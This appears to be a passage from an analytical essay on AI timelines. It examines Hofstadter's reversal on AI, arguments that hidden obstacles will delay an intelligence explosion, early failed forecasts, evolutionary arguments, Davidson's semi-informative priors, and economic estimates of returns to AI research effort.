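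The engineers seemed mystified. Several of them expected general human-level AI within thirty years and were not frightened by that. Mitchell came to think that Hofstadter feared something they had not considered, that creativity and feeling might be easy to produce, a mere "bag of tricks". Hofstadter told her that if a small chip could imitate Chopin, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

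Hofstadter still strongly doubted the premise of the singularity at this point, though he added that Kurzweil might be right after all and that everyone would then be caught off guard. The introduction to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* treats his 2023 remarks as a stronger version of what he had been saying in private since at least 2014. That is true of his fear but not of his forecast, because in those earlier years he was terrified of something he thought unlikely. Mitchell said in a 2022 podcast that he hadn't thought it was going to happen back then but had been "kind of worried" about it.

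Hofstadter continued to criticise AI in print. In *The Atlantic* in January 2018, he described giving Google Translate a passage about a couple who own everything in pairs, such as his car and her car. The French word for "his" or "her" matches the gender of the thing owned rather than the owner, so the translation read as if the couple had "his car and his car". A human translator would have seen the problem at once and found a way round it. Hofstadter argued that the program was processing words without any understanding of what they were about.

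In June 2022 Hofstadter made a similar case against GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in *The Economist*. He and a colleague had asked it nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Its answer was that this happened in October 2016.

In the June 2023 interview, only a year after that article, Hofstadter described the collapse of his core beliefs as a "very traumatic experience" and said that AI might soon eclipse humanity. Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. A commenter under the transcript wondered whether the interview was fake because it was so unlike remarks of his that *The Atlantic* had just published.

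### What changed his mind

Hofstadter's account begins with AI advances that came faster and faster. After winning at chess, programs beat some of the best Go players, and then they got better at translating, answering difficult questions in ordinary language and even writing poetry. Hofstadter had long defined intelligence by the ability to find the essence of a situation. In July 2023 he told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that two years earlier AI could not do this reliably, but that now it was doing it all the time.

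He was also surprised by the kind of machine that had done it. The networks behind language models are *feed-forward*, meaning that signals pass through their layers in one direction, from input to output. Hofstadter's theory of the self depends on loops, as the title of his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop* suggests. He said he would never have believed that deep thinking could come out of a feed-forward network, and he now suspected that the human mind was less complex than he had imagined.

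But he may have conceded more than necessary. Several commenters under the transcript pointed out that a language model produces one word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and then runs the whole network again on the longer text. Information moves in only one direction during each run, but the process as a whole forms a loop because the model's output becomes part of its next input, much as a person rereads their notes before writing the next line. The commenters disagreed about how much information this loop carries. Even if it carries a lot, the design is far simpler than a brain, so Hofstadter was still right to be surprised that it could do so much.

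His evidence has weaknesses too. He was reporting impressions of how chatbots behave, and an impression of understanding can mislead, as Rodney Brooks's argument about performance and competence suggests. In 2023 Mitchell argued in *Science* that language models' test results can also mislead, for instance when the training data included the questions or their answers.

### What follows from the reversal

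Hofstadter's prediction failed only in part. He had thought that nothing much simpler than a brain would produce full human intelligence, and in June 2023 he did not claim that anything had. He said the systems still made so many mistakes that we couldn't call them more intelligent than us. But he had also expected translation, poetry and the grasp of analogies to require a brain-like machine, and he was wrong about that. His estimate of centuries had depended on those abilities being out of reach.

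Hofstadter changed his mind about when machines will match and then surpass people, but an intelligence explosion needs more than that. It also depends on whether AI research gets harder faster than AI researchers get better, and he gave no argument about this. Boris, the invented researcher who expects human-level AI in 2040 and no explosion for another century, could accept nearly everything Hofstadter said about recent progress without changing his forecast. The accelerating progress Hofstadter described was what people had achieved up to 2023, mostly before AI could do much of the work.

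Hofstadter's new dates deserve little weight. He mentioned five years and twenty years, which would be 2028 and 2043 counting from the interview, but he said he had no way of knowing. By his own account, his old forecast was wrong by centuries, which gives little reason to trust his new one. People who expect a long wait can no longer cite him, but his reversal is only weak evidence that the wait will be short.

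### How far one convert should move a reader

When a famous sceptic changes his mind, it makes a good headline, but hardly anyone reports that another famous sceptic still holds the same view. The effect of this can be large, as in the following example with invented numbers.

Suppose there are 100 prominent pessimists, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of having changed their mind by now if human-level AI is near, but only a 5 per cent chance if it is far off. A reader who thinks both possibilities equally likely picks one pessimist in advance and later learns that this person has changed their mind. That is four times as likely if human-level AI is near, so the reader should raise the probability that it is near from 50 to 80 per cent. If the reader instead picks nobody and just hears that at least one pessimist has changed their mind, the probability should stay close to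 50 per cent, because the chance of hearing this is over 99 per cent even if human-level AI is far off.

Hofstadter's case is somewhere between the two. Most people heard of his views on language models because he changed them, but IEEE Spectrum picked him for its 2008 report long before anyone could know which sceptics would change their minds. A fair count would follow every sceptic in that report, as well as any optimists who now expect an intelligence explosion later than they once did. Brooks, for example, has kept to his long timeline.

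Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice, because Hofstadter was reacting to chatbots that anyone could use. Someone who had already shortened their timeline because of GPT-4 learns from him only how an expert on analogy judges what it does. His judgment is useful, since he knows better than most people what to look for, but it should count for much less than a second, independent piece of evidence.

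The best reason to give Hofstadter's reversal extra weight is that he didn't want to make it. People usually need stronger evidence to accept an unwelcome conclusion than a welcome one. Hofstadter said he hated the prospect and thought about it practically every day, so wishful thinking can't explain why he came to believe it.

Fear might explain some of Hofstadter's change of mind, though, because frightened people can overestimate what frightens them. EMI had terrified him before, and human-level AI did not follow. But he didn't shorten his timeline then, and he was still talking of centuries in 2008. That makes his change of forecast in 2023 more informative than his fear.

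The same reasoning applies to his earlier pessimism. If he badly wanted minds to be too deep for machines to match, his estimate of centuries was partly a hope, and it deserved less weight in 2008 than people gave it because of his reputation.

Mitchell learned the subject from Hofstadter and heard his fears first-hand at Google, but at that time she thought general human-level AI was more than a century away. In the 2022 podcast, some months before GPT-4 appeared, she still thought it would be harder to achieve than many people supposed. Like Brooks, she objected to forecasts based on faster hardware, because our knowledge of how intelligence works had not grown exponentially. This is a reason to expect a long wait only if people have to understand intelligence before they can build it, which the claim about a hundred Nobel prizes also assumes.

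## The argument from hidden obstacles

Rodney Brooks thinks AI still lacks several big ideas, and Douglas Hofstadter once thought it was a hundred Nobel prizes short of its goal. Neither could say what most of the missing discoveries were. Some pessimists treat that as the main reason for a late date: the difficulties that will cost the most time are ones nobody has met yet, so no forecast includes them. In steps, the argument runs like this:

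1. People who forecast an intelligence explosion add up the time needed to overcome the difficulties they know about.
2. Large AI projects have regularly run into difficulties that nobody foresaw.
3. The work that remains before an intelligence explosion will probably bring more of them.
4. So present forecasts are probably too early.
5. The hidden obstacles may be enough to delay an intelligence explosion until after 2100.

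One can accept the first four lines and reject the last. An event forecast for 2031 that comes three years late still happens this century. To delay it past 2100, the obstacles would have to be very numerous or very hard to overcome, and the first four lines give no reason to think they are.

The opening line also applies to only some forecasts. An engineer who lists the abilities that AI lacks and guesses how long each will take allows no time for anything missing from the list. But if test scores rose steadily for ten years while researchers kept running into unexpected obstacles, the trend already includes the time they lost. Extending it leaves out only obstacles that are worse or more frequent than those of the past ten years.

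Still, extrapolating a trend can miss a limit on further progress. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann gave an example from brain-machine interfaces. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated this trend and expected the method to be as fast as speech by 2020. But sending the bits took great concentration and was far more tedious than talking. A chart of bits per minute did not show this limit, and Nordmann thought that removing it would require much better knowledge of how thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain.

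### What the early forecasters got wrong

I. J. Good's own forecasts are among the best evidence that AI is harder than it looks. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found many early predictions and read them in context. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1989. He expected an "explosion" once such a machine was good enough to design a better one. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eleven years, the middle of his estimate had moved fifteen years later, from 1979 to 1994.

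The writer Michael Shermer later joked about this pattern in *In the Year 9595* (2012), predicting that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be".

Other pioneers were just as hopeful. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

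Part of the trouble was that the early researchers misjudged what kind of problem they had. Many believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought, and they expected to find out how people think within a few years. Their methods worked on small, carefully simplified problems but failed on larger ones. When the computer scientist Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, he found it in a state of "explosive growth". By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were looking more difficult. This is good evidence that AI projects meet unforeseen difficulties, although the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had published a substantial critique during the early years.

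Psychologists call a more general version of this error the *planning fallacy*. People estimate how long a project will take by imagining the steps in their plan, so they leave out problems they can't foresee, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The usual remedy is to ignore the plan and look up how long similar projects took. That is hard here because nobody has ever built a human-level machine.

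The evidence of failed forecasts is also weaker than commonly believed. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in several kinds of work, such as jobs in rough surroundings or face to face with customers. A 1970 magazine article quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article contains errors such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

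Not everyone shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years. The other 42 per cent expected them to take more than 50 years. That meant after 2022, so their prediction was not too early. From about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

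Over about fifteen years, a small group of colleagues who shared many assumptions made most of the forecasts that failed. Their errors show that leading experts can be wrong by half a century when a field is young. Experts have also underestimated progress, as Hofstadter did with translation and Brooks did with programs that understand code. This history is a better reason for wide error bars than for moving every date later.

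### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045, the date Ray Kurzweil had given. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen wrote the article with his colleague Mark Greaves. They argued that the more scientists understand about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. This *complexity brake*, as they called it, would be a reason to expect hidden obstacles to keep appearing.

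AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out Allen and Greaves's case premise by premise. Faster hardware is not enough without the right software, and there are three ways to get the software. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail, but they still understood little of it, and discoveries about the brain come irregularly. Engineers could copy a brain from scans, but they would also need to know how the scanned parts behave. Or researchers could build something equivalent from scratch, but AI research appeared to be a long way from that and was not speeding up. Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake applied to this work too.

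Within days, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can use better scanning to model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that building something does not always require understanding it. But Allen and Greaves's argument was strongest against simulation, the route he chose, as the long struggle to simulate a 302-neuron worm suggests.

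Since then, nearly all the progress has come from building systems from scratch. Engineers trained large networks on text, and the networks learned to translate, converse and write programs. The engineers did this without first finding out how a brain does these things, and they only partly understand how the trained networks do them. Training is a search that requires a measure of success and a lot of computing power, but much less theory. Obstacles to understanding therefore slow it much less than they slow neuroscience.

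AI Impacts makes a further criticism that would hold even if the brake were real. To conclude that researchers will miss a given date, one has to know how far they have to go and how fast they are moving. Allen and Greaves described both in words only. Slow progress over a long distance might still get there by 2045, and 2100 leaves another 55 years. (Whether each advance in AI takes more effort than the last is a separate question, with measurements of its own.)

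One remark from that debate favours the pessimists. Allen had pointed out that the AI of 2011 could not infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A reader commenting on *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* thought that by the time a machine could do so, "Strong AI" would probably not be far off. Chatbots have been able to make such inferences for several years, but many other difficulties remained, such as lasting memory. Few people in 2011 would have predicted them.

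### What evolution can tell us

Optimists reply that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so the problem can't be full of terrible obstacles, and clever engineers should be able to solve it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible for heavy things long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, found a gap in this reply. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We were therefore bound to find that evolution had succeeded here, however unlikely that was, just as a survey of lottery winners would find that all of them had won.

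Whether our existence is evidence at all depends on how we should reason from it, which is an unsettled question. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading answers with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up, learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

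Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so once you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

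The self-indication assumption makes easy evolution more probable by a factor of up to 10<sup>1000</sup>, so optimists who accept it can again cite our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But many people distrust a rule that produces near-certainty about biology before anyone has studied the biological evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence doesn't settle how easily intelligence evolves, and one has to look in the evolutionary record for facts that we were not bound to observe.

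Intelligence evolved partway more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors acquired such abilities but not that octopuses did, so the path from a simple nervous system to these abilities is probably not absurdly hard.

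This evidence covers neither what came before that common ancestor, including the first nervous systems, nor the last stretch from a crow's intelligence to a human's. An octopus's brain might also be a design that could never be scaled up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can't be scaled up to general intelligence.

The timing of evolution on Earth gives another clue about how many obstacles it faced. A step in evolution is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. In a model developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, if intelligence requires *n* hard steps in sequence, then among planets where it evolves, the share that have it by a fraction *f* of their habitable period is *f*<sup>*n*</sup>. Intelligence appeared on Earth about four-fifths of the way through. With seven hard steps, about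 a fifth of these planets (0.8<sup>7</sup> = 0.21) would have it that early. With 20 hard steps, about 1 per cent would, and with hundreds, practically none. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect doesn't cripple the argument from evolution, though it does weaken the argument if one rejects the self-indication assumption. The effect helps pessimists only a little, because it removes one reason to think that AI is easy without giving a reason to think it is hard. Engineers can also skip some of the evolutionary steps most likely to have been hard, such as the origin of life.

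Building AI would be much harder if engineers had to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought that even another century of growth at the usual rate would not close the gap unless better methods made up most of it. Language model developers did not need to simulate evolution because they started with text written by people, whose minds had already evolved.

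### How many obstacles it would take

The difference between a delay and a stall is easier to see with numbers. The ones that follow are invented. Suppose a forecaster has allowed for every known difficulty and expects an intelligence explosion in 2031. Suppose also that:

- the number of hidden obstacles is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting independent events with a known average;
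- each obstacle costs ten years on average, with delays spread exponentially, so that half last less than seven years and a few last for decades;
- researchers meet the obstacles one at a time, so the delays add up.

The mean date is then 2031 plus ten years for each expected obstacle. The median, the date with even chances on either side, comes a little earlier because a few very long delays pull up the mean.

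| Expected number of hidden obstacles | Mean date | Median date | Chance of a date after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2041 | 2035 | under 1% |
| 3 | 2061 | 2056 | 8% |
| 5 | 2081 | 2076 | 24% |
| 7.4 | 2105 | 2100 | 50% |

With three expected obstacles, the forecast moves from 2031 to around 2060. A government or a company would plan quite differently for the later date, but the chance that the explosion comes this century is still 92 per cent. A date after 2100 becomes more likely than not only with seven or eight expected obstacles, each causing a decade of delay on average, beyond those already known. The total delay would be about 69 years, roughly as long as AI has existed as a field, counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956.

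Seven obstacles would also cause a much shorter delay if researchers could work on all of them at once. The delay would then last as long as the slowest obstacle, about 26 years on average. But researchers may not discover some obstacles until they have cleared earlier ones, so the actual delay is probably somewhere between the totals for working on them one at a time and all at once. The delays might also have a common cause. If AI research is harder than anyone thinks, all the obstacles will tend to last longer. When few obstacles are expected, this makes very late dates more likely than the table shows.

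If there are again three expected obstacles, plus a 10 per cent chance of one more that nobody ever overcomes, the median moves only from 2056 to 2059, but the chance of no intelligence explosion by 2100 rises from 8 to 17 per cent. There is no longer a mean date, because in some cases the explosion never happens. The chance of a permanent obstacle would have to be about 46 per cent to bring the chance of an explosion this century down to 50 per cent.

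Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion will probably not happen by 2100 must therefore expect seven or eight temporary obstacles, a nearly even chance of a permanent one, or some mixture of the two. Evidence that AI projects run late supports expecting temporary obstacles, but it does little to support expecting a permanent one, because the late projects eventually succeeded. For example, machines took forty years instead of ten to win at chess.

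A permanent obstacle doesn't have to be technical. The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for other kinds in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. His first premise, according to Awret's introduction to a volume of replies, is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". Further premises lead from human-level AI to AI that is greater than human, and then far greater. Prinz (2013) gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples of defeaters. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and was unimpressed. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he explained "absent defeaters" as "absent anything that may get in the way".

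An exception this broad doesn't weaken an argument about what is possible, but it makes the argument of little use for predicting dates. Anyone who wants to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2100 has to estimate how likely the defeaters are, which would include war and a ban on AI research. According to Prinz, Chalmers expected human-level AI within centuries and each later stage within decades, so a defender of the singularity could have much the same timeline as the pessimists.

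### A forecast from failure alone

One can forecast from the long history of failure without guessing at obstacles. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a little about how other ambitious research projects tend to go. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same chance of success. Nobody knows that chance, so one starts with a guess and lowers it after each year of failure.

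As a simple example, suppose that in 1956 the chance of achieving AGI within the first year was 1 in 300. In the standard form of the calculation, the chance for the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(300 + *n*). By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. Over the eighty years from 2021 to 2100, this gives a probability of about 18 per cent for AGI.

Davidson's own central figures were close to that for 2100 and somewhat higher for the near future, partly because he also allowed for growth in the number of researchers and the amount of computing. He put the chance of AGI at 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35, and at about 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18.

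An 80 per cent chance of no AGI this century is higher than pessimists can get from a handful of hidden obstacles, but it comes mostly from the starting guess and very little from the record of failure. In the simple version, 64 years of failure only reduced the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected to the starting guess, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability.

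By design, the method also leaves out what we know about how close present systems are to AGI, so its estimate is a starting point to adjust in the light of evidence. If the progress of the past five years was, say, ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it doesn't, the probability would rise from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. Someone who wants to stay near Davidson's 20 per cent has to argue that this progress is almost no evidence either way.

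### Shortcuts, bypasses and tests

Forecasters who can't foresee every obstacle presumably can't foresee every shortcut either. A 2011 commenter on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with replies, expected AGI to come from "seemingly unrelated puzzle pieces suddenly and unexpectedly coming together". Language models came about somewhat like this, and they surprised both Brooks and Hofstadter.

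Pessimists can answer that shortcuts and obstacles don't cancel out, because a shortcut can save no more than the time remaining. If the known difficulties would take until 2031, then in 2026 the best possible shortcut saves five years, whereas one bad obstacle could add fifty. This is a good reason to put the mean date later than the date a plan suggests, but a weaker reason to move the median, because shortcuts might be just as common as obstacles even if each saves less time than an obstacle adds.

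A second complaint is that pessimists could have made the same argument before every success. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists obstacles that researchers have already overcome. Computers could hardly tell a cat from a car until 2012, when the neural network AlexNet did far better than its rivals. They couldn't beat the best Go players until 2016, and they struggled to talk coherently until GPT-3 in 2020. The page grants that more obstacles may remain, but argues that researchers will probably overcome them, since private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012. It adds that researchers will keep going unless humanity bans the research, which would be one of Chalmers's defeaters.

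A list of obstacles that researchers have overcome leaves out the ones they haven't. The same page says that computers struggled with cats and cars "for decades", which is the kind of delay that pessimists have in mind. The argument may have been wrong in 2011, but it was right in 1957, when Simon underestimated the obstacles. Because it can be made equally well in any year, it doesn't help determine whether the present is more like 1957 or 2011, which requires looking at the systems themselves.

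An apparent obstacle sometimes turns out not to be in the way, so nobody has to overcome it. In IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, John Horgan emphasized the *neural code*, the unknown rules by which signals in brain cells carry perceptions, memories and thoughts. If a thinking machine had to copy a brain, nobody could build one without that code. Even hopeful people expected to wait for it. A contributor to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) was "cautiously optimistic" that scientists would crack it within the next few decades.

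Scientists still haven't cracked the neural code, and language models work without it. Even when Horgan was writing, Koch and Tononi did not think a conscious machine would have to come from reverse-engineering the brain, according to a press column reposted in *When do post humans show up* (2010). Their article appeared in the same issue as his.

This case should worry anyone who is confident about which obstacle will hold AI back, because well-informed people chose one that looked very solid. But a pessimist can reasonably reply that nobody can assume in advance that researchers will find a way around an obstacle. Language models may also have avoided only part of the problem. If research needs something that brains have and language models lack, the neural code or some other fact about brains could still matter.

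The most serious objection is that nobody can test for an unnamed obstacle. Whatever AI systems learn to do, a pessimist can say that the real difficulty is still to come. In a comment on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a sceptic wrote that a prediction decades ahead with no clear milestones is "equivalent to a wild guess". He was criticising believers in an intelligence explosion, and one of them replied with a list of milestones, including programs that fix bugs automatically and machines that understand questions in ordinary language. AI has since reached both. It is just as fair to ask those who predict hidden obstacles for clear milestones.

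Pessimists can partly answer this objection by saying how often they expect obstacles to appear. If one person expects a hidden obstacle to halt progress once every three years on average, and another expects one every fifteen years, the chance of six years without a halt is about 14 per cent on the first view and 67 per cent on the second. Six such years would therefore favour the second view by about five to one. This test works only for obstacles that appear along the way. If machines could do every part of research except deciding what is worth studying, the obstacle would come at the very end, and progress would look smooth until they reached it.

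A weaker form of the argument survives these objections. Anyone whose forecast comes from adding up known difficulties should move it later, probably by years and possibly by a few decades, and should leave some probability for dates beyond 2100. The size of the adjustment depends on how many unforeseen difficulties there are and how long they last, and the history of AI gives only a rough idea of either. Anyone who thinks the explosion will probably not come this century needs a more definite argument, one that names an obstacle, such as a limit on computing power or data or a steep rise in the difficulty of research, and gives a reason to think it would last for most of a lifetime.

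## Diminishing returns to AI research

Many sceptics expect AI research to become so difficult that even a huge workforce of machine researchers could not speed it up for long. Boris, the invented researcher with a date of 2140, is one of them. Economists have already measured this growing difficulty in other fields.

### Why ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues collected much of the evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared progress in a field with the research effort behind it and found that the same effort was producing less and less. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues cite the same study for agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress has also taken far more research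 labour.

AI research should follow this pattern to some extent. Researchers tend to make the easy gains first, and nobody can make them twice. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Extra researchers also get in each other's way, because they try the same ideas or wait for each other's results.

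AI has kept advancing quickly partly because AI companies have kept hiring. According to figures Tadepalli uses, staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT. At that rate, a company with 5,000 researchers would have to employ everyone on Earth within 17 years.

In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth, ideas get harder to find, but better technology supports a larger population to find them. An intelligence explosion would need a similar process to happen much faster, with copies of AI systems in place of people.

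### The growth condition

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that when S doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let L be the amount of research labour. In the standard model, S grows at the rate

c · L^λ · S^(−β)

where the rate is a percentage per year and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 62 per cent faster. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve.

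As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many machine researchers. L is then proportional to S, so L^λ turns into S^λ times a constant, and the growth rate becomes

c · S^(λ−β)

with a new value of c. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. At exactly 1, it continues at a steady exponential rate.

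(This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p from the simplest model of the feedback loop, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Ord calls that exponent r, so his r is a different number from the ratio used here, although both have their threshold at 1.)

The table shows what happens when β is 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that software improvements alone currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, and the times in the table are based on the assumption that the first doubling after full automation takes that long.

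| r | Growth rate with each doubling of S | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls by 19% | Never | Never |
| 1.0 | Stays the same | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | Rises by 15% | About 17 | About 2.6 years |
| 1.9 | Rises by 87% | About 4 | About 9 months |

At r = 0.7, ten doublings bring the growth rate down to an eighth of where it started.

r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find, though people often assume otherwise. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings in the number of transistors, even though chip research was becoming much harder. If the chips could have done the research themselves, r would have been about 5. It would be lower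 for labour alone, because Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which also pays for equipment. Their evidence shows that β is above zero, but not whether λ is larger than β.

In the model, capability becomes infinite in a finite time when r is above 1, but an explosion does not require this. Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity. For example, if capability (A) rises at a speed proportional to A·log(A), its growth rate keeps increasing, but capability remains finite at all times.

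### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires records of how much the software improved and how much labour went into it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill assembled such records for three subfields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI. They measured labour by counting the different authors who published papers in each subfield.

Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, r was 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09, and for the remaining subfield the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

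Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three subfields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of S takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, which take about a year and a half.

This λ is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas the standard model limits λ to at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The growth in computing power over the same years is a likely explanation. Some innovations, such as the transformer, the network design behind language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If part of the progress came from larger computers, the estimate attributes too much of it to researchers, and Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r too high.

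The timetable also depends on the individual values of λ and β. Halving both would leave r unchanged, but a tenfold speed-up would then take about 17 doublings and 2.7 years.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out better tools for AI models and improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a more capable AI adds more to research than the estimates assume. The counts of authors could be wrong in either direction, since a subfield may borrow ideas from people who never publish in it.

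### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, objects to this trade of numbers for quality. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He therefore separates two kinds of progress:

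- *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all;
- *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks that AI can do.

Progress eventually stalls if AI only gets cheaper to run or only learns to do more tasks. If AI becomes ever cheaper to run but still cannot do a tenth of research tasks, people have to do them, so research can go at most ten times faster unless something can substitute for those tasks. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, and its machine workforce never grows. So there are two values of r, one for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1.

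His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It comes from comparing how fast the computing power needed for a fixed job has been falling, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast research staff has been growing, about 2.4-fold a year. A gap that small could easily be measurement error.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. He looks at how working time is spread over short and long tasks in METR's test suite, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more computing power. This gives an estimate of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

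The margin for capability may be smaller than it appears. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges meant to cover the published evidence, the median for capability was only 2.01. For two of the inputs, the middle of the range is well below the value he used for his central estimate. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

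A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Nearly half the uncertainty about the outcome came from how fast AI becomes more efficient. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of that speed. Dividing them by the growth in research staff gives an r between about 1.07 and 1.36 for three of them and 0.10 for the fourth. The fourth estimate comes from researchers who retrained old network designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 that did not depend on scale.

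This estimate strongly supports the pessimistic view, but it probably overstates the problem. A company that stopped adding chips today would still have enormous computers, and an innovation that works well at that scale would still bring a large gain. However, such innovations might be harder to find without scaling up further, so the estimate can't be ignored.

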